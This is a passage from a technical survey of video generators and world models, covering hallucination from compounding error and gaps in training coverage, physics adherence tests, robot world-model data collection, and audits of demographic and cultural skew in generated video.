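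Developers can reduce compounding error by adding noise to the past latents during training while still training the network to predict the clean next latent. The network then learns to rely less on small details of the history and to correct slight flaws instead of copying them. This also prepares it for the noise that Dreamer 4 and Hansen and Wang's model add to past latents during generation. However, the noise makes fine detail in the history, such as a small number in an inventory, harder to read.

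Random noise only crudely imitates a model's real mistakes, which are often systematic. Training can imitate them more closely by having the model generate a few steps and then predict the recorded next frame from that generated history. This works well when there is only one correct future, but when events are random, the recorded frame can be the wrong target. If a Pac-Man ghost went left in the generated history and right in the recording, the model is trained to make the ghost jump across the board.

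Neither method helps much once the history is false but looks normal. After the Pong ball has teleported, the frames are as clean as any in the training data, and they contain no sign that the rally should have ended.

### Errors the model rates as unlikely or likely

Some false videos have low probability under the model that generated them, and others have high probability. Zheng, Wu and colleagues (October 2026) use this difference in *Risk Decomposition for Hallucination-Aware Video Sampling*, a study of open video generators. They take the videos that have negligible probability in the real world and split them by $p_\theta$, the probability the generator assigns to each video.

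Zheng and colleagues use the term *low-density sampling risk* for the tendency of sampling to produce videos to which the model assigns low probability. They define it as the average of $-\log p_\theta$ over the generated videos. In their example, a ball suddenly jumps across the frame, even though the model has correctly learned to give continuous motion a much higher probability. Mode interpolation is one way this can happen. They use *high-density drifting risk* for cases like a ball that bounces higher each time with no added energy, a video to which the model may assign high probability. They measure this second risk with an outside score of physical plausibility, since nobody can calculate the real-world probability of a video.

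A sampler can reduce the first risk by favoring videos to which the model assigns high probability. Zheng and colleagues use an existing method, *latent refinement*, which estimates the clean video, adds fresh noise to return to the same noise level, and repeats. In an idealized analysis, this cycle samples from the square of the model's density, rescaled to sum to one. If a correct video has a probability of 90% and a false one 10%, refinement lowers the false one to about 1%. But if the false video starts at 60%, refinement raises it to 69%. Refinement therefore makes errors more likely when the model already gives the false outcome the higher probability.

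HA-Sampler uses a second model to guide each refinement cycle, without retraining the generator. The second model is trained to predict how videos continue, and it gives a high *surprise* score to footage that it predicts badly. In each cycle, HA-Sampler decodes the estimated clean video, calculates its surprise score, adjusts the added noise in the direction that lowers the score, and estimates the clean video again.

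Zheng and colleagues tested two image-to-video generators on Physics-IQ, which compares generated clips with recordings of real physical experiments and scores them up to 100. They also tested Wan 2.2 on VideoPhy, which rates the physical common sense of text-generated clips from 0 to 1.

| Sampler | Physics-IQ, Wan 2.2 | Physics-IQ, SkyReels-V2 | VideoPhy, Wan 2.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 26.34 | 20.90 | 0.26 |
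| Refinement only | 27.86 | 22.95 | 0.24 |
| Guidance only | 26.35 | 21.05 | 0.26 |
| HA-Sampler (both) | 28.44 | 23.78 | 0.30 |

The combination scored highest in each column, but the gains are small, and on Wan 2.2 the parts of the Physics-IQ score that measure timing and pixel accuracy got slightly worse. The choice of seed may account for some of the gain. In a separate test, Zheng and colleagues generated several candidates per prompt and picked one at random. With two candidates, the standard sampler scored 27.74 and HA-Sampler 27.54. The standard sampler also scored higher with four candidates, and HA-Sampler scored higher only with eight.

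Choosing among candidates worked better than changing the sampler. When Zheng and colleagues selected the clip with the highest probability under the generator from eight standard clips, the score was 30.88, compared with 26.38 for a random pick. This suggests that the model already assigns lower probability to many physical errors. Selecting by the outside surprise score worked almost as well, with a score of 30.51.

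The evidence that HA-Sampler reduces the second risk is much weaker. Average surprise fell by less than 0.2%, from 0.4149 to 0.4142. Because the sampler is designed to lower surprise, this figure would probably fall even if the videos were no more physically plausible. Zheng and colleagues also warn that favouring probable videos may suppress rare but physically valid events.

### When the seed sets the physics

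Few viewers would notice if an object in a video fell smoothly but at the wrong speed. *PhysWeep* (Khanbayov and Kurban, 2026) tested whether video generators produce the physical quantity that a user asks for. Each generator received a simple drawn scene, such as a disc about to fall, and a prompt describing the gravity, such as that of the Moon or Jupiter. A program then tracked the disc in the generated clip and calculated the gravity by fitting the law of free fall to its path. On footage from a simulator, the program recovered the true values almost perfectly.

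Researchers had proposed two explanations for how a generator handles an unusual request. It might fall back on a single default, such as Earth's gravity, or stop at the nearest value common in its training footage. Khanbayov and Kurban tested three open generators, LTX-Video, CogVideoX-5B and DynamiCrafter, on five kinds of scene and six physical quantities.

The results fitted neither explanation well. On CogVideoX, one seed gave a gravity of about 11.4 m/s² whether the request was for 5, 7, 9.8, 12 or 15, and another gave about 7.1 across the same requests. The falls were smooth and matched the law closely, so these values weren't tracking errors. Averaging over many seeds would hide the pattern by giving a value that no single clip shows. The seed should select among the futures that the request allows, but here it determined the gravity and the request had almost no effect, much as a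 world model can ignore an action.

Rejecting the other two explanations is not enough to show that the seed determines the result, because, as Khanbayov and Kurban prove, their test would also reject both if the output were pure noise. They therefore calculated how much of the variation between clips the seed accounts for. It accounted for 92% for CogVideoX's falling disc but only 34% for DynamiCrafter's. The evidence was decisive in five of the eight combinations of generator and quantity that they could assess. The bouncing balls are also a less clear case than they seem, because on CogVideoX and DynamiCrafter they kept between 97% and all of their speed at each bounce, regardless of the prompt. The seed explains most of the small differences, but in practice this looks a lot like a single default.

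When DynamiCrafter received a second frame showing how far the disc should have fallen, instead of a description in words, it produced almost no fall, so a clearer instruction didn't solve the problem. A *VLM judge*, a vision-language model that rates videos, also failed to detect the problem. Its ratings had almost no relation to how well the motion fitted a physical law, and it gave full marks to a clip that dissolved into texture noise.

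The test has limited coverage. In ten of the eighteen combinations, the program could not measure motion in any clip, sometimes because the clips were too short. LTX-Video mostly left the disc hanging near its starting point. All three generators are older open models, and the plain drawn scenes differ from the footage they trained on. Khanbayov and Kurban cite Thozhiyoor and colleagues, who measured falling objects in realistic scenes from newer generators and found that the objects' acceleration tended towards one fixed value below Earth's gravity. That study didn't vary the requested gravity, so it doesn't show whether newer generators would follow a request for a different value.

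## Training coverage and the case that gaps in it cause hallucination

Hansen and Wang argue that world models hallucinate mainly because their training data contain too few examples of some situations. If they are right, better data should reduce hallucination even if the network stays the same. Testing this requires defining "too few".

### Coverage and the density ratio

*Coverage* is how densely the training data sample the cases that a model later has to predict. State coverage concerns situations, such as standing in front of a tree in Minecraft. Action coverage concerns the controls, such as holding the mouse button down or letting go. Joint coverage concerns combinations of the two, and it can be poor even when state and action coverage are both good. For example, a dataset can contain thousands of trees and thousands of moments with the button released, but hardly any players standing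 idle in front of a tree. A model trained on it may show the trunk cracking when the player isn't hitting it.

How much a rare case matters depends on how often it comes up in use. The *density ratio* compares the two frequencies:

$$w(s,a) = \frac{p_{\text{use}}(s,a)}{p_{\text{train}}(s,a)}$$

where $s$ is a state and $a$ an action. Suppose a robot takes a certain action in 1% of recorded cases, while a planner tries it in 50% of the cases it simulates. The ratio is 50. Suppose also that the model is wrong 40% of the time about this action and 1% of the time about all others. Its error rate on new recordings of the usual kind is then about 1.4%, but in the planner's simulations it is 20.5%.

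A developer who knows the ratio can weight each training example by it, so that the training mix matches the intended use. In a set of 10,000 recorded cases, the 100 with the rare action would each get a weight of 50, and the rest would each get a weight of about 0.5. The result then depends heavily on those 100 cases. For estimating an average error, the weighted set is only about as informative as 396 equally weighted cases. Weighting also adds no variety, so if the robot always reached from the left in those 100 cases, the model still has no example of reaching from the right.

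If the action never occurs in the recordings, the denominator is zero and there is nothing to weight. The model then needs new recordings, or it has to generalize from other cases.

### Familiar parts in unfamiliar combinations

*AnyGoal* (Nam, Mahajan et al., 2026) introduces a set of tests for gaps in joint coverage. One is based on Push-T, a standard task in which an agent pushes a T-shaped block to a target position. In the expert recordings, an agent far from the block nearly always moves towards it. The new task, Avoid-T, asks the agent to go to a corner without touching the block. The agent's positions, the block's positions and the movements are each familiar from Push-T, but Avoid-T combines them in an unfamiliar way, with the agent moving away from the block.

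Let $\mathcal{Z}_k$ be the values that the $k$-th feature of the state takes in training, such as the block's position, and let $\mathcal{A}$ be the actions taken. Every possible combination of these lies in

$$\mathcal{C}^{\times} = \mathcal{Z}_1 \times \cdots \times \mathcal{Z}_K \times \mathcal{A}$$

The training data cover only part of this set. The test tasks stay within the set but include many combinations that are rare or missing in training. To confirm this, Nam and colleagues checked each feature separately against its training range and density, then estimated the density of the complete combinations.

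They trained several world models on Push-T alone and planned with each on the old and new tasks. In Stack-T, the agent must push the block onto the target with the opposite rotation, so the two shapes form a plus sign.

| Model | Success on Push-T | Avoid-T | Stack-T |
|---|---|---|---|
| LeWM | 84.7% | 27.3% | 46.0% |
| SMWM | 84.7% | 85.3% | 32.0% |
| DINO-WM | 74.0% | 11.3% | 40.7% |
| DriftWorld | 43.3% | 0.0% | 19.3% |
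| Predictor given the true positions | 92.7% | 100.0% | 70.7% |

In the last row, a network that received the true positions instead of images succeeded every time, so the movement in Avoid-T isn't hard to predict. The other models had to work from images, and familiar positions in new combinations can produce unfamiliar images. DINO-WM still fell to 11.3%, even though its image encoder had already been trained on a large collection of pictures.

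LeWM and SMWM share the same basic design and training recordings, so comparing them helps test the coverage argument. SMWM is also trained to infer the action between two consecutive latents, so its latents have to retain whatever the action changes. On Avoid-T this extra training was enough to prevent the drop, so the gap in the data did not by itself determine the outcome. On Stack-T, though, SMWM did worse than LeWM.

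Prediction error did not reliably indicate how well the models planned. From Push-T to Avoid-T, one-step prediction error rose by 42% for LeWM and 59% for SMWM, but of the two, only LeWM planned worse. DriftWorld's error fell by 29%, but it failed every attempt. DriftWorld works in pixels, and the agent covers few of them, so the planner may have missed the one relevant change.

Contact between objects was harder to predict. In another pair of tasks, a robot arm trained to insert a peg into a slot had to pull it out. Success rates fell from 71–74% to 17–25% even for the three predictors that received the true state, so the images can't be the cause of their failure. The network had to predict how the objects push on each other in combinations that were rare or absent in its training data.

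Expert recordings are especially likely to leave such gaps. If an expert always takes the same action in the same state, a model that ignores the action can predict these recordings without error. More recordings of the same expert wouldn't expose the fault, because this model and a correct one would make the same predictions on them.

Nam and colleagues looked for signs of this in LeWM by holding the state fixed, substituting other actions, and measuring how much the model's internal representation changed. The representation changed less where the goal strongly constrained what the expert did. A shortcut that ignores actions would produce this pattern, although low sensitivity doesn't prove that the model is wrong, as with the action-shuffle ratio.

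They don't conclude that training data must contain every combination. Suppose there are 100 possible agent positions, 100 block positions and 10 actions, which makes 100,000 combinations. As long as the agent touches nothing, its next position depends only on its current position and its action, which have just 1,000 combinations. A model that has learned this could predict the agent's next position even if the training data never paired that agent position and action with the block's current position. Once the agent touches the block, both positions matter and the reduction largely disappears. This fits the results for contact, but generalization would work this way only if the model learned such a rule, which current training methods don't guarantee.

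### Recordings of success

Most robot recordings exist to train policies by imitation, so they show people completing tasks. In such data, when a gripper closes near a carrot, the carrot nearly always rises. A world model can learn this sequence without learning how precise the grip has to be. When a policy then closes the gripper two centimetres too far to the left, the model may still show the carrot rising. *PlayWorld* (Yin, Mei and colleagues, 2026) calls this *hallucinated success* and found that it was the most common failure of models trained on human-collected data.

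They addressed this by letting a robot play. A vision-language model proposes a task based on what is on the table, such as sliding the carrot towards the bowl, and a general-purpose robot policy attempts it. Unusually worded tasks make the policy less predictable, which is useful because it produces slips, collisions and missed grasps. The system can run unsupervised for up to eight hours, including overnight, and it collected 30 hours of data in total.

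In a controlled comparison, Yin and colleagues further trained copies of the same pretrained video model on six hours of either demonstrations, people playing freely with the objects, or robot play. They then replayed the actions from more than 500 real clips in each model and compared the generated frames with the real ones. The scores below are LPIPS, which measures visual difference using a neural network's features. Lower scores mean the generated frames are closer to the real ones.

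| Training data | Success | Missed grasp | Slide | Slip | Deformation | Collision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human demonstrations, 6 h | 0.084 | 0.080 | 0.090 | 0.090 | 0.108 | 0.086 |
| Human play, 6 h | 0.086 | 0.071 | 0.089 | 0.088 | 0.100 | 0.080 |
| Robot play, 6 h | 0.082 | 0.066 | 0.077 | 0.078 | 0.099 | 0.074 |
| Robot play, 30 h | 0.071 | 0.064 | 0.073 | 0.072 | 0.094 | 0.076 |

With the amount of data held constant, switching from demonstrations to robot play lowered the score (lower is better) for missed grasps by about 18% and the score for successes by only 2%. As the coverage argument predicts, the improvement was largest for events that demonstrations rarely show. Increasing the play data from 6 to 30 hours improved successes by 13% and missed grasps by 3%, while collisions got slightly worse. More data of the same kind therefore helped successes more than rare events.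 To focus more on rare events, Yin and colleagues gradually shifted training towards clips unlike any successful demonstration, which slightly improved most of the scores for slides, slips and collisions further.

They also used the models to predict how often 18 robot policies would succeed, and compared the predictions with 20 real trials per policy. For the model trained on robot play, predicted and real success rates correlated at 0.88. The model trained on human play did worst in this test, and its predictions were often blurry, although it had beaten the model trained on demonstrations on most kinds of failure in the table. Yin and colleagues suggest that varied data can hurt if they don't resemble what the policies do. In terms of the density ratio, people playing with a carrot may cover regions that no robot policy visits. The robot-play data had an advantage here because they, like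 most of the test clips, came from a learned policy.

Better predictions also made the model more useful for training policies. Practice inside the robot-play model raised their real-world success rates by up to 65%. But the model still hallucinated, and long training could make a policy rely on the model's errors.

In *World-VLA-Loop*, Liu, Bai and colleagues (2026) focused on a narrower gap. They collected *near-success* recordings, in which the robot almost completes the task but fails because its gripper is slightly out of place. These look much like successes, so the model has to distinguish them by small differences in position. The team first trained the model on 35,000 simulated clips from 23 tasks, then on roughly 50 successes and 50 failures for each new task.

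To measure the effect, they checked whether the generated video ended in the same outcome, success or failure, as the real attempt.

| Training | Simulated task 1 | Simulated task 2 | Real robot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without near-success recordings | 60% | 66% | 54% |
| Without reward prediction | 68% | 70% | 80% |
| Full system | 92% | 90% | 90% |

If half the test attempts were successes, a model that always showed success would score 50%, and the first row is not far above that. Leaving out the near-success recordings also made the dataset smaller, which may explain part of the drop. The second row points to a cause other than data. The full system also predicts from the video latents whether the attempt succeeds, and this prediction is trained together with video generation. Removing it made the videos less accurate, even though the recordings stayed the same.

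Liu and colleagues then used the model to train a robot policy, recorded the new policy's real attempts, added them to the data and repeated the process. Success at placing a cup on a plate rose from 13.3% to 36.7% after one round and 50.0% after two. Success at pushing a cube into a dustpan rose from 26.7% to 40.0% and then 53.3%. An improved policy makes different mistakes, so the density ratio changes during training. After the first round, for instance, the policy had learned to move in front of the cube because the model wrongly predicted the result of that movement. The second round addresses this problem, which a fixed dataset can't solve. Each success rate comes from only about 30 physical attempts, so the evidence for the size of the gain is weak.

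### MMBench2 and the argument built on it

The robot studies changed the data for a few tasks. To test coverage across many tasks, Hansen and Wang built MMBench2, a dataset of 427 hours of video from 210 simulated tasks. The tasks include walking, handling objects, navigating mazes and playing Atari games. Each of the 65,600 episodes includes actions and rewards, and each task has a running simulator. The recordings mix expert behaviour, deliberately disturbed expert behaviour, random actions, no actions and human play.

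The dataset has 200 training tasks and 10 held-out tasks. Each training task has 260 episodes, but an episode can last 25 steps in a short manipulation task and 1,000 in an Atari game. As a result, the 20 largest tasks account for 26% of all frames and the 20 smallest for only 0.7%. If frames are sampled at random, the model rarely trains on the small tasks.

Hansen and Wang conclude that hallucination is primarily a problem of data coverage, which developers can address without a new architecture. They give three reasons: errors are concentrated where data are sparse, giving sparse tasks more weight reduces the errors, and a small number of new recordings restores much of the performance where there were no data.

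### Sparse data and errors

For the first premise, Hansen and Wang mapped where the agent or main object had been in the training data for four tasks, and compared these maps with a signal of tokenizer error. The signal was strongest in rarely visited places, especially near the edges.

In their wider results, how well coverage predicted failures depended on how it was measured. They tested whether simple statistics could identify the tasks on which the model ignored actions or produced divergent rollouts. The number of training frames per task was a weak predictor, with an AUROC of 0.596 for ignored actions and 0.534 for divergence. Nearest-neighbour distance, which reflects how isolated a case is, did better, at 0.814 and 0.731.

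The frame count probably fails because tasks differ in how much there is to cover. A pendulum on a cart looks much the same in every frame, so a short recording may be enough. In an Atari game with many screens, episodes of a thousand steps can still leave most situations uncovered. Gaps in coverage could still cause hallucination, but a developer can't find them by counting hours of video.

Another possible explanation is that models hallucinate more in scenes that are harder to predict. The amount of motion in a scene, which doesn't directly measure training coverage, predicted divergence with an AUROC of 0.927, better than either measure of coverage. Rarely visited places may also be harder to predict for reasons other than sparse data, such as collisions with a wall at the edge of the map. A correlation between sparse data and error can't separate these causes, so the case that coverage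 gaps cause hallucination depends on experiments that change the training data.

### Resampling by task

Hansen and Wang continued training their model without new recordings, but sampled each task, instead of each frame, with equal probability. The 20 smallest tasks then supplied about 10% of the training examples, up from 0.7%. On new episodes from the 200 training tasks, the rollouts' PSNR advantage over repeating the last frame grew by 0.88 dB, which corresponds to about 18% less squared error. The action-shuffle ratio rose by 0.29, so the model also made more use of the actions.

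Some of this gain may come from the additional training rather than the new sampling, because the comparison is with the model before that training. Two further runs help separate these effects. The rollout gain was 0.42 dB when only the tokenizer trained with the new sampling, and 0.68 dB when only the dynamics model did. If the effects add up, about 0.22 dB of the 0.88 dB gain would have appeared with ordinary sampling too. The change in the action-shuffle ratio is clearer evidence of the new sampling's effect, since it came almost entirely from resampling the dynamics model's data.

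Resampling didn't improve PSNR on the 10 held-back tasks. Reconstruction fell from 17.34 to 17.12 dB, and rollouts stayed more than 12 dB worse than a repeated frame. LPIPS improved from 0.389 to 0.348, and the action-shuffle ratio from 1.12 to 1.29. The lack of progress in PSNR doesn't count against the coverage argument, because these tasks never occur in the training data and resampling can't add them.

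A more serious limit is that this method balances training across tasks but not within them. Choosing Pong more often, for example, repeats its many rallies as much as the few moments just after a point. The experiment therefore supports the premise for neglected tasks, but it doesn't test whether the method would help with rare events within a familiar task.

### Fifty new trajectories per task

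To test the third premise, Hansen and Wang collected 50 new trajectories for each of the 10 held-back tasks and 10 familiar ones, and trained both parts of the model further on them. They repeated this with several sources of data, including curiosity-driven collection, which simulates possible trajectories in the model, uses a runtime signal to estimate where the model's predictions are worst, and carries out the trajectory that scores highest on that signal in the simulator. The control score measures the planner's performance from 0 to 1, and random actions score 0.118.

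| New data | Reconstruction (dB) | Rollout gain (dB) | Action-shuffle ratio | Control |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (model resampled by task) | 17.21 | −12.52 | 1.29 | 0.276 |
| No actions | 34.74 | +0.66 | 1.55 | 0.163 |
| Random actions | 35.81 | +2.66 | 2.00 | 0.228 |
| Curiosity | 36.05 | +3.00 | 2.00 | 0.325 |
| Expert | 35.86 | +2.84 | 2.04 | 0.362 |
| Human play | 37.11 | +3.89 | 2.42 | 0.362 |
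| All combined | 37.91 | +4.02 | 2.34 | 0.390 |

Every type of new data repaired most of the images. Even recordings in which the agent did nothing raised reconstruction quality by more than 17 dB, because they show what the new task looks like. But these recordings lowered the control score from 0.276 to 0.163. Recordings of random actions also improved the images and worsened control. Judged by video alone, both models would have seemed much improved.

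This result is a reason for caution about image quality, but it doesn't isolate the dynamics model. Hansen and Wang's planner starts its search from actions suggested by a policy that imitates recorded behaviour, and it ranks futures with a learned reward predictor. The policy and the reward predictor can't learn much from recordings of an idle agent. The planner may also do better with expert data because they show the policy exactly what to do.

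Curiosity-driven data, collected without an expert or human player, raised the control score to 0.325, about 90% of the 0.362 reached with expert data or human play. But the model had already reached 76% of that score with no new data, so the new trajectories closed a little over half of the remaining gap. Each control score is based on only three episodes per task, so the difference between 0.325 and 0.362 could be due to chance.

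The best source of training data also depended on the test. Hansen and Wang scored the models separately on expert trajectories and on human play. On expert trajectories, the rollout gain was 2.64 dB after training on expert data and 2.20 dB after training on human play. On human play, the gains were 3.04 dB and 5.58 dB, respectively. This is good evidence that coverage matters, because the amount of data was the same and the data that matched the test gave the larger gain both times. It also means that whether a dataset has good coverage depends on its use.

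### From coverage to cause

The experiments support the claim that data gaps cause many hallucinations. They give less support to the stronger claim in Hansen and Wang's abstract that hallucination is "inherently a data coverage issue". All of their own models have 350 million parameters and nearly the same design, and experiments that change only the data can't rule out effects of architecture and size.

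Hansen and Wang's tokenizer scored about 21 dB lower on held-back tasks than on familiar ones, while Wan 2.1 and three other general-purpose tokenizers had gaps of less than 1 dB. The general-purpose tokenizers had trained on far more data, so their success fits the coverage argument. But it also shows that a tokenizer doesn't need recordings of the particular task if it has learned from enough other images. These tokenizers differ in design as well, so it's unclear how much of their advantage comes from data. After training on the held-back tasks, Hansen and Wang's tokenizer reached 38.04 dB on them and was again the best.

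SMWM's result on Avoid-T and the effect of reward prediction in *World-VLA-Loop* are more direct counterevidence, because in both cases changing the training objective improved the result with the same recordings. Mode interpolation is another exception, because the gaps between Aithal and colleagues' clusters were correctly empty in the data and more data could not fill them, although more examples of the clusters did help.

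Hansen and Wang acknowledge that their results may not hold for models with billions of parameters, or for real robots with noisy sensors and a partial view of the scene. *PlayWorld* and *World-VLA-Loop* provide some evidence from real robots, but only with a few objects on a table.

### Actions learned in one place and used in another

Dreamer 4 helps to show which kind of coverage a model needs. Video with a log of every key press is much scarcer than ordinary video, so Hafner and colleagues tested whether the model needed the log for every part of Minecraft. They trained it on video with logged actions from the ordinary overworld, but only on unlabelled video from the Nether and the End, two regions with their own terrain and creatures. The model could still follow a player's actions in those two regions.

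This works even though the data contain no labelled combination of these actions and these places, which the strictest definition of joint coverage would require. Walking forward or turning the camera has much the same effect everywhere, so the model can learn that effect from labelled play in one region and learn what another region looks like from video alone. Nam and colleagues describe this kind of reuse for an agent that touches nothing.

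The model had no images of Hansen and Wang's held-back tasks, with or without actions. The idle recordings supplied the images and repaired most of the picture, much as unlabelled video does for the Nether, but they couldn't show the effects of actions specific to the new tasks.

For actions that work the same way everywhere, then, wide visual coverage matters more than labels in every location. If an action's effect depends on the place or the object, the model still needs examples of that dependence. In Minecraft, water poured from a bucket flows in the overworld but evaporates in the Nether, so a model that transferred the overworld result would wrongly predict water on the ground in the Nether. Similarly, a difference of a few millimetres in a robot's grip determines whether a cup rises or slips, and unlabelled footage of successful grasps doesn't show where that boundary lies.

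## Which people, places and events video generators under-represent

Hansen and Wang could count the frames in their own dataset, but most companies that sell video generators keep their training data secret, so auditors study the output. They give the generator neutral prompts, such as "a doctor walks down a corridor", make several videos per prompt and label who or what appears in each. They then measure skew as the difference between how often each appears and a reference share.

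### Three references for one set of videos

Suppose 70 of 100 generated videos of "a doctor" show a man, while men make up 55% of doctors in the user's country and 75% of doctors in the training videos.

| Reference | Men in the reference | Measured skew |
|---|---|---|
| Equal shares | 50% | +20 points |
| Population | 55% | +15 points |
| Training data | 75% | −5 points |

Comparing the generator's output with equal shares shows how strongly it defaults to one group, while a comparison with population shares shows whether it misrepresents the profession. A comparison with the training data shows whether the model exaggerated the imbalance it learned from. Here the model slightly reduced that imbalance, although it still shows far more men than women.

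In *Mem2Fair*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) used Wan 2.2 to generate eight videos for each of 50 occupations, then calculated the average gap between the share of men in each occupation's videos and a reference share. The gap was 0.384 when the reference was 50% men and 0.605 when it was 25%. With the 50% reference, two commercial generators, Seedance 2.0 and Kling 2.6, had gaps of 0.299 and 0.439. Kling's gap corresponds to an average split of about 94 to 6.

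*Mem2Fair* also introduces a method for reducing the skew, which keeps a running count of each gender by occupation and adds "male" or "female" to the next prompt when one has appeared less often. This cut Kling's gap to 0.073, so Kling could show the under-represented gender when asked. A skewed default therefore doesn't prove that a model lacks the examples it needs to depict a group. To find out whether it does, a tester has to request the group and check the result.

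### VMDT's fairness tests

*VMDT* tested seven text-to-video models with 1,086 fairness prompts. Some concern social stereotypes, for example about occupations, and others ask the model to make a decision. One decision prompt asks for a video of a recruiter hiring either a male or a female candidate as a pilot, and the video must show the face of the person hired. Scores for both kinds run from −1 to 1, where 0 means even treatment and a positive score means the model favours a given group. A third score, *overkill fairness*, measures historically false diversity, such as Black female Founding Fathers. It runs from 0 to 1, and lower is better.

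| Model | Male: stereotypes | Male: decisions | White: stereotypes | White: decisions | Old: stereotypes | Old: decisions | Overkill |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VideoCrafter2 | 0.31 | 0.20 | 0.49 | −0.30 | −0.74 | −0.94 | 0.31 |
| CogVideoX-5B | 0.50 | 0.15 | 0.22 | −0.14 | −0.84 | −0.86 | 0.30 |
| OpenSora 1.2 | 0.45 | −0.06 | 0.72 | 0.12 | −0.88 | −0.94 | 0.31 |
| Vchitect-2.0 | 0.37 | −0.01 | 0.47 | −0.02 | −0.87 | −0.84 | 0.28 |
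| Luma | −0.23 | 0.24 | 0.59 | 0.35 | −0.79 | −0.89 | 0.32 |
| Pika | −0.23 | −0.69 | 0.61 | 0.33 | −0.69 | −0.87 | 0.32 |
| Nova Reel | 0.10 | −0.19 | 0.23 | 0.17 | −0.72 | −0.55 | 0.45 |

The strongest and most consistent skew was against older people. All seven models favoured White people in the stereotype prompts, but three of them showed the opposite skew in decisions. The gender skew varied more. Luma showed more women in the stereotype prompts and more men in decisions, so a single bias score for Luma would hide both tendencies.

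Compared with image generators, the video models leaned more towards men and White people but made fewer historical overkill errors. *VMDT* interprets this as a trade-off between demographic balance and historical accuracy. Among the seven video models, only Nova Reel clearly fits this pattern. Its male score is closest to zero, and it made the most historical errors. The other six have nearly the same overkill score, although their male scores for stereotypes range from −0.23 to 0.50.

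Other audits look at how generators portray a group as well as how often it appears. Nadeem, Sohail and colleagues (2025), in *Gender Bias in Text-to-Video Generation Models*, found significant gender bias in Sora with both neutral and stereotypical prompts. *VEAT Quantifies Implicit Associations in Text-to-Video Generator Sora* (2026) used embeddings (numerical summaries of the videos) to measure how closely Sora associates groups with pleasant or unpleasant things. It found significant race and gender bias and warned against naive attempts to correct it through the prompt. The evidence here on disability comes from still images. *Investigating Disability Representations in Text-to-Image Models* (2026) describes an earlier survey in which people with disabilities assessed generated pictures. These often showed disabled people as wheelchair users or as sad or lonely, and sometimes made the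 equipment more visible than the person.

### Cultures and landmarks

Prompts that name a particular culture test what a model can depict, not only what it shows by default. For *CultureVidBench*, Han, Su and colleagues (2026) wrote 1,000 prompts about objects, social practices and rituals in 12 countries, and had people rate videos from seven generators. They report that the models did substantially worse on under-represented regions, and worse on practices and rituals than on objects.

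Some of these failures may be ordinary failures to follow a prompt. Two models got similar scores for showing the right cultural elements and for showing the requested action. On a scale from 0 to 1, Wan 2.2 scored 0.49 for both, and Veo 3.1 Fast scored 0.77 and 0.73. Culturally appropriate writing, such as the text on a festival banner, was a clearer weakness, and no model scored above 0.44 for it.

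Liu and Zhang (2026), in *Are Video Generation Models Geographically Fair?*, came to a more favourable conclusion about Sora 2, calling its knowledge "relatively uniform" across regions. They generated videos of 500 tourist attractions, and people rated them against real photographs on a scale from 0 to 5.

That conclusion depends on treating any difference below one point as practically equal. Attractions in the Americas averaged 3.62 and those in Asia 2.93, and the 95% confidence interval for the gap, 0.38 to 0.99, excludes zero. Europe scored 3.02, close to Asia, so the results don't show a simple advantage for rich Western countries. The human scores cover only eight African and five Oceanian sites. Famous buildings are also an easier test than wedding rituals, because tourists often photograph them and they don't move.

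### Rare events

Accidents, hail and fallen loads raise the same coverage problem for driving models, but auditors need far more videos to measure how often they appear. Suppose one real dashcam clip in 1,000 shows a crash, and a generator reproduces that rate. An audit of 400 generated clips would have a 67% chance of containing no crash. Auditors would need about 3,000 clips for a 95% chance of seeing at least one.

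Matching the real rate of an event may also be the wrong goal. An engineer testing a car's emergency braking needs crashes to appear far more often than they do in ordinary traffic, so the density ratio for crashes is high. It is usually more practical to request the event and check whether the model shows it correctly.

Liu and Zhang's study of landmarks measures this problem for uncommon objects. They used Wikipedia page views as a proxy for how much footage of each landmark the model had probably seen. Page views and human scores had a rank correlation of 0.23, where 0 means no relation and 1 a perfect one. Lesser-known landmarks tended to score slightly worse, and this is very unlikely to be due to chance.

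The prompts may have hidden part of the gap. Each used three to six sentences based on a real photograph, which gave Sora 2 much of the information about what an obscure landmark looks like. In a separate test on 50 attractions, one-sentence prompts lowered an automatic judge's average score from 3.78 to 3.49. The landmark result also doesn't transfer directly to crashes, where the model has to get the motion right as well as the appearance.

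*VMDT* also tested combinations, such as a wetsuit in the same video as a person in a grey sweatshirt. Five of the seven models got fewer than 37% of these prompts right, while Luma reached 77.8%. Rarity may not be the cause of the low scores, because showing two specified things together can be hard even when the pair is common.

### What recording, processing and sampling contribute

Skew can enter when people choose what to film. It can also enter when developers filter clips, write captions and tune the model, or when the finished model samples a video.

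Captions can create a skewed default even if the footage is fairly balanced. Suppose a dataset contains 60 videos of male doctors and 40 of female doctors. All the men are captioned "doctor", but 30 of the women are captioned "female doctor" and only 10 "doctor". Men then appear in 86% of the videos captioned simply "doctor", and the model may learn that the word means a male doctor. Filtering can have a similar effect if it removes more clips of one group than another.

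*From Preferences to Prejudice* (Cai, Qiu and colleagues, 2025) compares outputs with training data for two older open models, ModelScope and VideoCrafter-2. Cai and colleagues searched WebVid-10M, a public collection of captioned video, for 42 activities such as baking and driving. On average, men made up about 45% of the people whose gender they could identify. In videos generated from prompts that named an ethnicity but no gender, the share was 74% for ModelScope and 88% for VideoCrafter-2. The video data alone therefore can't explain why the models generate mostly men. Cai and colleagues suspect that the bias comes from the image generators these models were built on, but they didn't test this.

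Cai and colleagues tested *preference tuning*, in which developers train a generator further to raise its score from a *reward model*, a network that predicts which pictures people prefer. They tuned a faster version of VideoCrafter-2 separately with three existing reward models and two they built to favour one gender. In the table, a positive preference means the reward model favours men.

| Reward model used for tuning | Its gender preference | Men in the generated videos |
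|---|---|---|
| None | – | 90% |
| HPSv2.0 | +0.60 | 96% |
| HPSv2.1 | −0.10 | 61% |
| PickScore | −0.12 | 69% |
| Built to favour men | +1.53 | 98% |
| Built to favour women | −0.74 | 65% |

The starting generator was the same each time, so the results are strong evidence that preference tuning can change who appears. The output always shifted in the direction the reward model favoured, but a stronger preference did not always produce a larger shift. HPSv2.1 favours women only slightly, yet tuning with it changed the output more than tuning with the model built to favour them.

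Comparing finished models gives weaker evidence. T2V-Turbo, a tuned version of VideoCrafter-2, showed 92% men, up from 88% for VideoCrafter-2, even though its developers had used HPSv2.1. They had combined HPSv2.1 with two other reward models, so the increase can't be attributed to any one of them.

At the sampling stage, most generators use *classifier-free guidance*, which strengthens the prompt's influence. In an idealized form, guidance of strength $w$ samples from

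$$p_w(x \mid c) \propto p(x)\left(\frac{p(x \mid c)}{p(x)}\right)^w$$

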